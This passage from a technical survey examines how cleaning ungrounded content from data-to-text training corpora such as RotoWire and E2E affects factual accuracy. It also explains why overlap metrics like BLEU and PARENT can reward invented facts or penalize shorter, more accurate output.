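*Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* reports that, for some games with two reports, one is in the original training data and the other is in the test or validation data. This overlap could raise every system's scores a little, but it should do so both before and after cleaning.

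Even if the gains are real, the deletions may not have produced all of them. Wang's cleaning also converted number words to digits and corrected rounding. Both changes could make copying easier to learn. For example, a system can't copy a 6 from the table if the report spells it "six". Wang did not test these changes separately from the deletions.

### What RG precision leaves out

Most of the ungrounded material in RotoWire is about earlier games, coming games and events during play. RG precision doesn't penalize a system for inventing a winning streak or giving the wrong next opponent, because neither claim fits a record type. Wang notes this weakness. The 91.46 for NCP therefore means that about 91% of the figures in its reports are right, counting only figures that the extractor recognizes and that are of a kind found in the table. It doesn't measure how much of the whole text the table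 supports.

So the measured gain is in figures such as Howard's 26 points, which a system could have copied correctly even before the data was cleaned. This fits Wang's conjecture that ungrounded numbers make it harder for a system to learn when and where to copy. The main reason to think cleaning reduces invented streaks is that the training loss rewards a system for producing such claims only if they appear in its training reports.

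The extractor also makes mistakes. The journalists' reports scored only 94.79 on the original test set, according to Li and colleagues, and 92 with the extractor that Thomson and colleagues trained for their newer data. Some of the missing points may be errors by the journalists, but most are probably misreadings by the extractor. The template system from the original RotoWire study scored 99.94 in Li and colleagues' comparison. It fills numbers into fixed sentences, which are easy for an extractor to read.

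The extractor's errors could inflate the gain from cleaning. The cleaned reports are plainer, with a vocabulary of 8,800 words compared with 12,700 for the same games before cleaning. A system that learns to write plain sentences about statistics may score higher partly because the extractor makes fewer errors on them.

### ENT's collapse into a template

After training on the cleaned reports, ENT opened nearly all of its own reports with the score and then a remark that one of the teams "were the superior shooters". Wang puts the frequency at 97.8%.

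Wang traces the problem to the design of ENT's memory. ENT updates it word by word to follow changes of topic, but in these reports the topic usually changes only between sentences. The system therefore defaults to a sequence common in its training data. Wang saw a similar pattern in the output of the original ENT, and the cleaning made it worse. This is likely because the deletions removed much of the varied material between the statistics, which left the remaining reports more alike.

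The collapse explains the odd combination of scores in ENT's row. Reports that always include shooting figures contain many facts that are easy to copy, which raises both the fact count and RG precision. Journalists mention those figures in only some of their reports, so selection precision falls. NCP did not collapse in this way. Wang attributes this to NCP's separate planning step, which selects the content before the model starts writing.

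### Supplying the missing facts instead

In 2020, Thomson and colleagues objected to the deletions because they remove some of the most common sentences in basketball reports, such as those naming each team's next opponent. A system trained on the cleaned reports does not write these sentences, although the purpose of the task is to do what the journalist did. The researchers left the reports unchanged and added to the input the date, day of the week and stadium for the current game and for each team's next game, along with each team's division and conference.

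The experiment used data from a newer database and split it by season, with 2014 to 2016 for training, 2017 for validation and 2018 for testing, so that neighboring games in the training data couldn't leak information about test games. RG precision rose from 70–71% to 75–77%, depending on the rule for stopping training. Content selection and ordering also improved. All of these differences were statistically significant over ten runs, but the change in BLEU was not.

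This improvement looks about as large as the gain from Wang's deletions, but the two were measured differently. Thomson and colleagues extended their extractor to recognize the new facts, including the days of the week. A system could now lose points for guessing the wrong day, while one with the day in its input could copy it. The improvement therefore includes claims that Wang's measure ignored. The added data did not cover recent form, so the improvement does not extend to winning streaks. Thomson and colleagues caution that researchers have yet to show whether these automatic scores agree with human judgements of quality.

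### Later results on the cleaned corpus

Researchers have since used RotoWire-FG mainly as a benchmark, with cleaned reports for both training and testing. On the full version, which has more games and richer tables, Wang's ED-CC scored 82.16 on RG precision, 94.21 on NCP and 93.72 on ENT. All three scores are higher than those from cleaning only the original training reports. But the test games also changed, so the extra gain can't be attributed to any one change.

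Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation*, fine-tuned two pretrained language models, T5 and BART, on the same corpus. Pretraining on large amounts of other text did not by itself take their RG precision past that of the best older systems. Both improved when a separate component first chose the relevant records and turned them into simple sentences, which the language model then rewrote as a report. (The table in the paper by Liu and colleagues gives ENT 98.89 and the template system 93.72, which reverses Wang's figures.)

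In *Tree-of-Text*, Chiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the tables to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without training it on the reports. They compared seven ways of prompting it. Their own method splits the tables into smaller ones, has the model write a short text about each, and merges the texts.

| System | How it learned or received the task | RG precision on RotoWire-FG |
|---|---|---|
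| ED-CC | Training from scratch | 82.16 |
| ENT | Training from scratch | 93.72 |
| NCP | Training from scratch | 94.21 |
| Li and colleagues' system | Training from scratch | 94.75 |
| T5 | Fine-tuning | 92.75 |
| BART | Fine-tuning | 94.71 |
| T5 with record selection | Fine-tuning | 97.15 |
| BART with record selection | Fine-tuning | 97.53 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Prompting, seven methods | 93.54–95.11 |
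| Template system | Hand-written sentences | 98.89 |

In the later studies, models trained on clean data still made some errors. Without record selection, T5 and BART got 5 to 7% of the extracted facts wrong. None of these studies trained a model on both the cleaned and the uncleaned version of the same reports, so they don't show how much cleaning helps a pretrained model. The studies also did not all use the same extractor, so differences of a point or two between them mean little.

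Chiang and colleagues also had three people check the reports for ten of the games by hand. Reports written with chain-of-thought prompting, a standard method in which the model reasons step by step, contained an average of 2.11 facts that contradicted the table. Reports written with Chiang and colleagues' method contained an average of 0.44, the same as the journalists' reports, even though the two methods were only 1.6 points apart on RG precision. The hand count has a similar limitation to the automatic one, though. It includes facts that the table supports or contradicts, but has no category for claims that the table doesn't cover.

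Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) did count such claims in *Input Matters*. They asked two large language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to summarize 30 professional games from logs of every play. They used the models as released, with instructions but no example reports, and presented each log in three formats. One researcher then marked the errors in all 180 summaries by hand. A "third straight victory" counted as uncheckable because it can't be confirmed from a single game's data.

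| Errors per 100 words | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 4.29 | 3.82 |
| Wrong numbers | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Uncheckable claims | 0.05 | 0.04 |

That is about one uncheckable claim in every five summaries, whereas the RotoWire journalists wrote about five ungrounded sentences per report. The two counts use different categories, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain it fully. The models often got numbers wrong even though the logs contained the information, but they seldom added a streak. This fits the idea that systems learn to invent streaks by imitating reports that contain them. The prompt may also have discouraged such claims, and Sundararajan and colleagues did not fine-tune the same models on journalists' reports for comparison.

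## Why did BLEU fall, and did the writing get worse?

When Wang trained the three basketball systems on cleaned reports, more of their figures matched the tables, but all three scored lower on BLEU. NCP dropped the most, from 16.50 to 10.25. The main cause is that BLEU penalizes texts shorter than the reference, and the systems had learned to write short reports while the test reports kept their full length.

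### How BLEU is calculated

BLEU counts the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that an output shares with its reference. In "26 points and 13 rebounds", for example, "26 points" is a 2-gram and "26 points and 13" is a 4-gram. The n-gram precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Each n-gram is counted as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so a system can't raise its score just by repeating a common word.

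The score combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the precisions, and BP is the brevity penalty. For an output of c words and a reference of r words,

BP = 1 if c ≥ r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU's brevity penalty prevents a system from getting a high score by writing only a few safe words. If an output is half as long as the reference, the penalty reduces its score to 37% of what it would otherwise be. Researchers usually add up the counts over the whole test set before applying the formula, and report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

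### Wang's scores taken apart

The table below gives the test results. The geometric means follow from the precisions that Wang published.

| System | Training reports | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Geometric mean | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-CC | Original | 43.22 | 17.64 | 9.16 | 5.81 | 14.2 | 1.00 | 14.19 |
| ED-CC | Cleaned | 45.75 | 17.14 | 9.05 | 5.98 | 14.4 | 0.61 | 8.68 |
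| NCP | Original | 49.77 | 21.19 | 11.31 | 7.46 | 17.3 | 0.96 | 16.50 |
| NCP | Cleaned | 56.33 | 23.92 | 12.42 | 8.11 | 19.2 | 0.53 | 10.25 |
| ENT | Original | 53.23 | 23.07 | 12.78 | 8.78 | 19.3 | 0.84 | 16.12 |
| ENT | Cleaned | 55.03 | 21.86 | 11.38 | 7.38 | 17.8 | 0.57 | 10.17 |

All four of NCP's precisions rose after cleaning, and their geometric mean went from 17.3 to 19.2. If the brevity penalty had stayed at 0.96, NCP's BLEU score would have risen to about 18.4. Instead the penalty fell to 0.53, which reduced the score to about half the geometric mean.

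The lengths of the training reports predict this figure. The original reports average 337.1 words and the cleaned ones 205.9. A system that writes at the length of the cleaned reports, scored against references of the original length, should have a brevity penalty of

exp(1 − 337.1/205.9) = exp(−0.637) = 0.53

The exact match is partly luck, because the 205.9-word average includes the newer games that Wang left out of this comparison. Before cleaning, reports on the same set of games averaged 334.3 words, which would give 0.54. Still, NCP's reports seem to be about as long as the ones it was trained on.

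The other two systems don't show the same clear rise in precision. ED-CC's precision rose for single words and 4-grams but fell slightly for 2-grams and 3-grams, so the geometric mean hardly changed. For ENT, three of the four precisions fell. Even with an unchanged brevity penalty, its BLEU score would have dropped from 16.12 to about 15.0, so roughly one point of its six-point loss is not due to length. On the development set, however, all four of ENT's precisions rose.

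Even NCP's higher precision is not clear evidence of better text, because precision can rise when reports get shorter, even if the sentences are no better. BLEU counts a word or phrase as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference. A longer report is more likely to exceed that number, and the extra uses lower its precision.

When Wang trained and tested the systems on the full cleaned corpus, the BLEU scores were much higher: 20.80 for ED-CC, 21.23 for ENT and 23.86 for NCP. The games and tables had changed too, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the references, but they do show that a system trained on cleaned reports need not score low. In the same test, the template system scored only 12.09 even though it got nearly every figure right, because its fixed sentences resemble few of the journalists' sentences.

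### Why an uncleaned reference can reward invented text

The journalist's report on the Rockets game says that Houston "has won 2 straight games and 6 of their last 7". Suppose a system can't find either figure in its input data and writes "Houston has won 3 straight games and 5 of their last 7." Both figures are wrong. Counting the full stop as a word, the invented sentence still shares 11 of its 13 words (85%) with the journalist's sentence, 8 of its 12 2-grams (67%), 5 of its 11 3-grams (45%) and 2 of its 10 4-grams (20%). These percentages are far above the precisions of any system in the table. A system that leaves the sentence out loses all of this overlap and writes a shorter report.

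Length alone can have a large effect on BLEU. If NCP, after training on the cleaned reports, had written 10% more text with the same n-gram precisions, its score would have risen from 10.25 to about 11.9, whether or not the extra text was true. RG precision excludes claims about recent form, so it would not show whether the extra text included false ones. Wang also warns that invented facts can raise BLEU.

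The bias can also affect which version of a system researchers keep. Wang used BLEU scores against uncleaned development reports to decide when to stop training.

Dhingra and colleagues use Michael Dahlquist as an example of the problem. In the reference sentence, he is a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the band isn't in his infobox. The researchers wrote three possible outputs, all with his correct dates, and scored them with BLEU and with their own metric, PARENT, which also uses the table.

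| Output, after the name and dates | Supported by the infobox? | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | No | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| A drummer | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| A drummer from Seattle, Washington | Yes | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first because it has the same structure as the reference and shares the words "in the" and "band" with it. The third sentence is correct and the most informative, but BLEU lowers its score for the extra words. PARENT ranks the three correctly, though the false sentence scores only 0.06 below the shortest true one. These are scores for single sentences, and BLEU was not designed mainly for that use.

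### How PARENT uses the table

PARENT stands for Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table. It gives each n-gram g a weight w(g) between 0 and 1 that estimates how well the table supports g. In the simpler of two versions, w(g) is the share of the n-gram's words that occur anywhere in the table. "Drummer" has a weight of 1 and "Silkworm" a weight of 0. The other version bases the weight on how often words in tables and words in references occur together in the training data.

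To compute precision, PARENT gives each n-gram in the output full credit if it occurs in the reference, and w(g) if it doesn't. "Seattle, Washington" gets credit from the infobox, while "Grateful Dead" gets none from either source. As in BLEU, the final precision is the geometric mean of the scores for n-grams of one to four words.

Recall has two parts. The first asks how much of the reference the output reproduces, but weights each of the reference's n-grams by w(g):

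reference recall = Σ w(g) over shared n-grams / Σ w(g) over all n-grams in the reference

Since "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, an output loses nothing by leaving it out. The second part, table recall, is the average share of each table entry's words that the output repeats in the same order. PARENT combines the two as

recall = (reference recall)^(1−λ) × (table recall)^λ

where λ sets the importance of the table. It can differ from one example to the next, and it is higher when the reference covers little of the table. On WikiBio, it averages 0.6. The final score is an F-score of precision and recall.

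To test the measure, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human comparisons between pairs of texts for 1,100 WikiBio tables. The workers considered how natural, faithful and informative each text was. The researchers turned these choices into one score per system and checked how closely the automatic scores correlated with it. They did this separately for four very different systems (a template and three neural networks) and for 13 settings of one neural system. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

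| Measure | Four different systems | 13 settings of one system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, another overlap score | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| RG precision, adapted to WikiBio | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| PARENT, simpler version | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

PARENT did best overall, but its correlation of 0.91 is based on only four data points. Its advantage over RG precision disappears for the 13 similar settings. Removing the weights w(g) lowered its average correlation from 0.84 to 0.17, so PARENT's performance depends mostly on the comparison with the table.

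Clean references would not make BLEU fully reliable. Among the 13 settings, its correlation with human judgments was worst when Dhingra and colleagues kept only references that the tables fully supported. Those references tended to leave out much of the table, so BLEU penalized systems that reported more of it.

PARENT also has serious weaknesses. In choosing the better of two individual texts, it agreed with people only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. It misses facts from the table that the output puts in different words. It also gives full credit for any n-gram that appears in the reference, whether or not the table supports it. Dhingra and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a system is unlikely to come up with a word such as "Silkworm" by itself. That is reasonable for the name of a band, but much less so for "of their last 7", a phrase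 that a basketball system learns from hundreds of reports.

The simpler version also matches words without regard to what they refer to in the table. It counts "Seattle" in "the Seattle band" as supported because the table lists Seattle as Dahlquist's birthplace. A RotoWire table has hundreds of entries and contains most small numbers somewhere, so almost any invented streak would look partly supported. PARENT therefore suits short tables of names and phrases better than box scores.

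### Shorter, less informative or worse written?

A lower BLEU score can mean that a text is shorter, contains less information, or has worse prose. The brevity penalty shows that the reports got shorter. NCP's went from about 96% of the reference length to about 61%, and ED-CC's from at least the full length to about 67%.

The useful measures of how much information a report gives are the number of correct facts in it and the share of the journalist's facts it includes. Multiplying Wang's fact counts by RG precision gives about 30.6 correct facts in NCP's average report after cleaning, compared with 30.0 before. For ED-CC, the number rose from 17.7 to 18.7. The share of the journalist's facts that each system reported fell by two to three percentage points, which is a small drop for reports that were about a third shorter. The reports also lost sentences about upcoming opponents and recent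 form, which the table couldn't support.

Testing whether the writing got worse requires people to read it. Wang treats BLEU as a reasonable stand-in for fluency and concludes that the systems became more accurate "without sacrificing fluency", but had nobody rate the writing before and after cleaning. N-gram precision is not enough to judge the writing because it covers at most four words at a time. Shuffling all the sentences of a report would preserve nearly all its n-grams and hardly change its BLEU score.

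One error Wang lists is a sentence that calls the Lakers the superior shooters while giving them 24 percent from three-point range and the Jazz "just 30 percent". Each short phrase is normal basketball writing, but the comparison makes no sense. In a larger example, all four of ENT's n-gram precisions on the development set rose after cleaning, although its reports had collapsed into a template.

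Wang did check 30 reports by hand for each of two systems trained on the full cleaned corpus. About 9% of NCP's sentences repeated earlier content and 5% were incoherent. An extra training task, in which the system had to put each number back in the right table cell, lowered these to about 4% and 2%. Only about 3% of the sentences from either system were ungrounded, or seven or eight in 30 reports, whereas the journalists' original reports have about five each. There is no matching count for a system trained on uncleaned reports, so the check can't show whether cleaning made NCP's prose better or worse. (For restaurant descriptions, Dušek and colleagues did count disfluencies on both sides.)

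BLEU has some value as a sign of good grammar. Dhingra and colleagues report that in a 2017 competition on WebNLG, a dataset of short texts about sets of facts, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of nine systems was 0.86 for grammar and 0.81 for fluency. PARENT did about as well on both and better on meaning, at 0.88 against BLEU's 0.78. But those systems differed widely in quality, and people had written the references specifically for the inputs. In Wang's comparison, the difference in length affects BLEU too much for the score to show how good the writing is.

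### Overlap and faithfulness in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show the same split between overlap and faithfulness in large language models. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on half of a dataset, then trained them to prefer the other half's references over versions with deliberately unsupported content. They measured faithfulness with a separate model that estimates whether the input and the output follow from each other.

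On restaurant descriptions, this raised Llama-2-7B's faithfulness score from 92.6 to 94.6 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while BLEU fell from 41.8 to 38.7. Across three models and three datasets, BLEU fell in eight of nine comparisons and the faithfulness score rose in eight. The exceptions were Mistral-7B on WebNLG, where both scores rose, and Llama-2-13B on the restaurant data, where both fell.

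Duong and colleagues also asked people to compare 125 pairs of sentences from ToTTo, a dataset in which each sentence describes a few highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table. The judges found the new method's sentence more faithful in 40.0% of pairs and the ordinary model's in 15.2%. The rest were ties.

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) compares two ways of generating text, using 500 ToTTo examples. Autoregressive models, such as GPT-2, write one word after another. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes. The strongest model in the study was LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. The researchers tested it as released and after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, with zero to ten solved examples in the prompt. Entailment in the table below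 is the average probability, estimated by another model, that the output follows from the input.

| Examples in the prompt | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: entailment | Fine-tuned LLaDA: BLEU | Fine-tuned LLaDA: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 21.83 | 0.615 | 23.28 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 | 23.91 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 0.565 | 21.99 | 0.552 |

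A single example nearly doubled LLaDA's BLEU score and lowered its entailment score. The highest BLEU score in the study, 24.15, came from the configuration with the lowest entailment score in this table. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two autoregressive models, scored at most 5.74 on BLEU. Both are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence about autoregressive models in general.

The references probably explain LLaDA's pattern. Merimi and colleagues gave the models only the highlighted cells, but some references name people who don't appear in those cells. In one case the input lists the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, and the reference adds the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA named Maisie Williams and the fine-tuned version named Colin Hanks. If the examples in the prompt contain similar additions, the model learns from them to include a name, just as a system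 learns from the basketball reports to include a streak. A wrong name lowers BLEU only slightly if the rest of the sentence matches. The researchers did not test this explanation by removing such references.

The researchers also sorted 30 outputs from each model by hand, all generated with three examples in the prompt. They judged 47% of LLaDA's outputs faithful before fine-tuning and 27% after, while the share with a swapped name or other entity rose from 23% to 40%. With so few outputs, chance could explain these differences. Entailment is also unreliable on its own. GPT-2 scored 0.297 with three examples, although none of its hand-checked outputs was faithful. The study did not measure omissions, so LLaDA's high score without examples may come partly from outputs that say very little.

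Word overlap isn't a good measure of faithfulness, even when an output is compared directly with its input. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested 29 automatic measures against human ratings of whether a text correctly represents its input. They calculated BLEU against the input facts rather than a reference text, and it correlated with the ratings at between 0.13 and 0.40. The best measures, which rely on language models, reached 0.64 on one dataset and 0.73 on the other.

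Even when the references contain almost nothing ungrounded, BLEU can favor the less accurate model. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared T5-large, an older model that they fine-tuned on WebNLG, with newer models that they only prompted. On the 2017 test set, T5-large scored higher than Google's Gemma-4-31B on both BLEU (58.6 to 53.7) and PARENT (0.693 to 0.667). But two language models that judged the outputs against the input facts rated Gemma higher, and one scored its faithfulness at 0.974, compared with 0.878 for T5-large. Fine-tuning had taught T5-large the typical wording of the references, which both overlap scores reward.

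However, the automatic judges missed most unsupported additions. One of the researchers checked 110 outputs each from T5-large and from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a prompted model, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. They found unfaithful content in 14 outputs from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron, a difference that could be chance. T5-large left out at least one input fact in 11 outputs, and Nemotron in only one. But all nine of Nemotron's faults were plausible additions that the input did not support, and T5-large had three more. The automatic judges caught only one of these twelve, so their scores mainly reflect contradictions and garbled names, not the unsupported additions that ungrounded references encourage.

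## Do added facts or missing facts do the damage?

The basketball journalists mostly added facts that the tables lacked. In 2019, Dušek and colleagues studied restaurant descriptions whose writers had both added facts and left out facts given in the input. They corrected the two faults separately and trained the same system on each version of the data. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the omissions. This is strong evidence about omissions, but the system had hardly ever added facts even before the corrections, so the experiment is weak evidence about invention.

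### One coffee shop, four descriptions

The dataset, E2E (short for "end-to-end"), has about 51,000 pairs of inputs and descriptions. Each input lists up to eight attributes of a place to eat: its name, type, food, price range, customer rating, area, suitability for families, and a nearby landmark. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019), crowd workers earned two cents per description. They were asked to mention every attribute but faced no penalty for skipping one. For a fifth of the data, the workers saw icons on a map instead of a list, which produced more natural wording but also more omissions, since it is hard to show in a picture that a place is a restaurant. In a hand check of 50 pairs, 30 descriptions matched the input, 11 left something out and 9 added something.

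One input describes Cotto, a riverside coffee shop near The Portland Arms with English food, prices below £20 and a low customer rating. Dušek and colleagues print four descriptions of it, and only one is accurate. The table below shows the other three and how the researchers' cleaning script changed the input.

| Description | Fault | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Gives "a price range of £20" | Price slightly wrong | Price range removed |
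| Puts Cotto in the city centre and gives no price | Wrong area, missing price | Area changed, price range removed |
| Calls it "a cheap coffee shop with one-star" near The Portland Arms | Missing food and area | Food and area removed |

The slot error rate, or SER, measures such faults ("slot" is another word for attribute):

SER = (added + missing + wrong values) / attributes in the input

Cotto's input has seven attributes. The description that wrongly places it in the city centre has one wrong value and one missing, so its SER is 2/7, or 29%. The script gave an SER of 17.69% for the whole training set.

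### Correcting the input instead of the text

Dušek and colleagues changed the inputs to match the descriptions instead of deleting sentences, as Wang had. Their script searches each description for phrases that express one of the eight attributes, then writes the values it finds into a new input. This is much easier to automate than correcting the text. A program can recognize "city centre" with a simple pattern, but to add a missing price it would have to rewrite the sentence. Deleting sentences would not restore a missing fact either, and the average description has only one or two sentences.

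The method depends on the small number of attributes, because an added fact of any other kind doesn't correspond to any attribute in the input. Dušek and Kasner (2020) note in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* that the slot error script for this dataset ignores phrases such as "with full service". SER therefore misses invented facts outside the listed types, as RG precision does.

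The script also makes mistakes. Dušek and colleagues checked 200 cleaned training pairs by hand and found an SER of 4.2%, with at least one error in 39 of the pairs. The script did not recognize the phrase "price range of £20" in Cotto's description, for example, so it removed the price from the input. The description still states a price, which is now ungrounded.

### Results on the original test set

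The main system, TGen, is an encoder-decoder that produces several candidate descriptions. In its basic form, it outputs the most probable one. An optional reranker estimates which attributes each candidate expresses and picks the candidate with the fewest errors. The researchers also tested SC-LSTM, a network with a learned gate that controls which attributes it expresses. The table gives averages over five training runs. All figures except BLEU are percentages of the input's attributes.

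| System | Facts corrected in the training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | SER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen, no reranker | None | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 | 63.37 |
| TGen, no reranker | All | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 65.87 |
| TGen, no reranker | Missing only | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 | 66.28 |
| TGen, no reranker | Added only | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 | 64.40 |
| TGen with reranker | None | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 | 66.41 |
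| TGen with reranker | All | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 66.24 |
| TGen with reranker | Missing only | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 67.00 |
| TGen with reranker | Added only | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.09 | 66.23 |
| SC-LSTM | None | 2.79 | 18.90 | 9.79 | 31.51 | 39.11 |
| SC-LSTM | All | 3.85 | 17.39 | 8.12 | 29.37 | 38.52 |

Full cleaning cut TGen's SER by 94% without the reranker and by 97% with it. Without the reranker, the number of completely correct descriptions rose from about 192 to 592 out of 630.

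Cleaning the training data also helped more than checking the output. The researchers tried a version of TGen that used the cleaning script, which also calculates SER, to choose among its candidate outputs. When trained on the original data, this version had an SER of 1.80, worse than the 0.97 of the basic system trained on cleaned data. For many inputs, the system trained on noisy data probably produced no complete candidate to choose from.

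BLEU hardly changed for the reranked system but rose by 2.5 points for the basic one. Unlike in Wang's experiment, cleaning led the basic system to mention more attributes, which probably made its texts longer and closer in length to the references.

Cleaning the data barely improved SC-LSTM. Dušek and colleagues suspect it needs placeholders where this dataset has actual names and values. It made errors on about 30% of attributes with either training set, so its result is weak evidence about cleaning in general.

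Readers also checked 100 of the reranked system's descriptions for each version of the training data, without knowing which version was which.

| Facts corrected in the training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | Slight disfluencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| Added only | 0 | 23 | 0 | 14 |
| Missing only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The paper describes a slight loss of fluency after cleaning, based mainly on small drops in several overlap scores. In the hand check, however, disfluencies fell from 14 to 5.

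### Why the test could show so little about invention

Correcting only the missing facts lowered the basic system's SER from 15.94 to 2.61, about nine tenths of the improvement from full cleaning. Correcting only the added facts lowered it to 13.09. This is strong evidence that systems learn to omit facts when the writers of their training texts omit them. It does not show that added facts are harmless, because the system trained on the original data added a fact only about three times in 630 descriptions, so cleaning could hardly reduce that kind of error.

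The test inputs also left little room for additions. They list 6.9 of the eight attributes on average, compared with 5.5 in training. Many list all eight, so a system can get a value wrong but can't add an attribute. The human references in the test set hardly add anything either. *E2E Refined Dataset* (Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura, 2022) corrected the labels by hand and found 16 added facts in the 4,693 original test descriptions, but 10,028 in the 42,061 training descriptions. The training descriptions had nearly as many added facts as missing ones (10,931).

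The cleaned test set is better for detecting invented facts because its inputs have more gaps. The next table gives the average number of errors on this set, out of 11,547 attributes.

| Facts corrected in the training data | Added, no reranker | Missing, no reranker | Added, with reranker | Missing, with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 1,135.6 | 45.6 | 415.4 |
| Added only | 2.2 | 1,340.2 | 6.0 | 373.6 |
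| Missing only | 49.4 | 328.4 | 42.8 | 162.0 |
| All | 19.0 | 151.2 | 7.8 | 83.0 |

Correcting the added facts cut additions by 94% without the reranker and by 87% with it. Correcting the missing facts had no such effect. Dušek and colleagues write that it reduced both kinds of error, but the basic system's additions rose slightly on both test sets. Each correction mainly reduced its own kind of error, as expected from the training loss. But there were few additions, and the paper does not report how much their number varied between runs.

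Without the reranker, full cleaning left more additions (19.0) than correcting added facts alone (2.2). The script's mistakes may explain this. Correcting added facts only puts attributes into the input, while correcting missing facts takes them out. Whenever the script fails to recognize a phrase like Cotto's "price range of £20", it removes an attribute that the text still states, which creates a new ungrounded fact for the system to learn from.

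The system omitted many facts and added few, which remains odd because the training texts did both about equally often. By Toyama and colleagues' count, the human writers left out only about 4% of the attributes in the original test set, while the basic system left out nearly 16%. One possible reason is that the system searches for the most probable description. Each added word multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so the search tends to favor short texts, which mention fewer facts of any kind. Dušek and colleagues point instead to the longer test inputs, which contain more attributes than the training inputs usually did.

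### Was it accuracy or variety?

Cleaning also made the training inputs more varied. Descriptions that had shared one input often got different inputs afterwards, so the number of distinct inputs in the training set rose from 4,862 to 8,362. The number of descriptions fell by a fifth because the researchers removed pairs that overlapped with the test set. A system might have improved because it was trained on more combinations of attributes, rather than because the pairs were more accurate.

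Dušek and colleagues conclude that accuracy was responsible, because cleaning the training data also lowered the basic system's SER on the cleaned test set, from 10.31 to 1.72. The inputs in that test set are as varied as those in the cleaned training set. But the system trained on the original data had not been trained on such varied inputs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of variety. The researchers planned further experiments to separate them.

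The partial corrections are somewhat better evidence. Correcting only the added facts must also have created new combinations of attributes, yet the basic system then omitted more on the cleaned test set. So variety alone doesn't seem to be enough to reduce omissions. This argument is incomplete, because the paper doesn't report how varied each partly corrected training set was.

### Cleaning with a trained model

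Hand-written patterns take work and suit only one dataset. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, replaced them with a neural network that reads a description and chooses a value for each attribute, or "none". Its training has four steps:

1. The network trains on the original, noisy pairs.
2. It then reads every training description and produces a new input for each.
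3. The program keeps the 40% of descriptions on which the network is most confident, drops the least certain values, and trains the network further on what is left.
4. After five rounds of this, the network relabels the whole training set.

Nie and colleagues then trained a basic encoder-decoder on the relabeled data. Their error rate is the share of descriptions with at least one missing or wrong value. It excludes added facts, and it is much higher than SER because one mistake makes the whole description count as wrong.

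| Inputs in the training data | Faulty descriptions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.37% | 66.15 |
| Relabeled without the repeated rounds | 28.89% | 66.49 |
| Relabeled after the repeated rounds | 2.07% | 65.63 |
| Relabeled with another team's hand-written rules | 1.75% | 63.81 |

The starting point is close to that of the other study, in which about 69.5% of the basic TGen's descriptions had at least one error. The trained network did almost as well as the hand-written rules.

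Crowd workers checked 100 test cases. The share of fully correct descriptions rose from 44% to 94%, and the share with a missing fact fell from 51% to 3%. The share with an added fact fell from 4.0% to 2.7%, a difference of one or two descriptions that could easily be chance. So this study, too, is mainly evidence about missing facts.

The relabeling had the same side effect as the script. In the original test data, the crowd workers found no human description that stated a fact missing from its input. After relabeling, 5.45% did, because the network had failed to extract a fact from the text. The network also replaced some figures with words. One input gave a price range of 20–25, but its description said "average prices", and the new input said "moderate". The new pair matched better, but a system can't learn from it when to write the figure. Nie and colleagues say that the method needs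 data with only moderate noise, and that they have no solution yet for corpora as noisy as RotoWire.

### What later versions changed

Toyama and colleagues' hand corrections also show the errors that the earlier cleaning missed. The researchers counted errors in the original training set, in the version that Dušek and colleagues cleaned, and in a version to which another team added more annotations in 2021.

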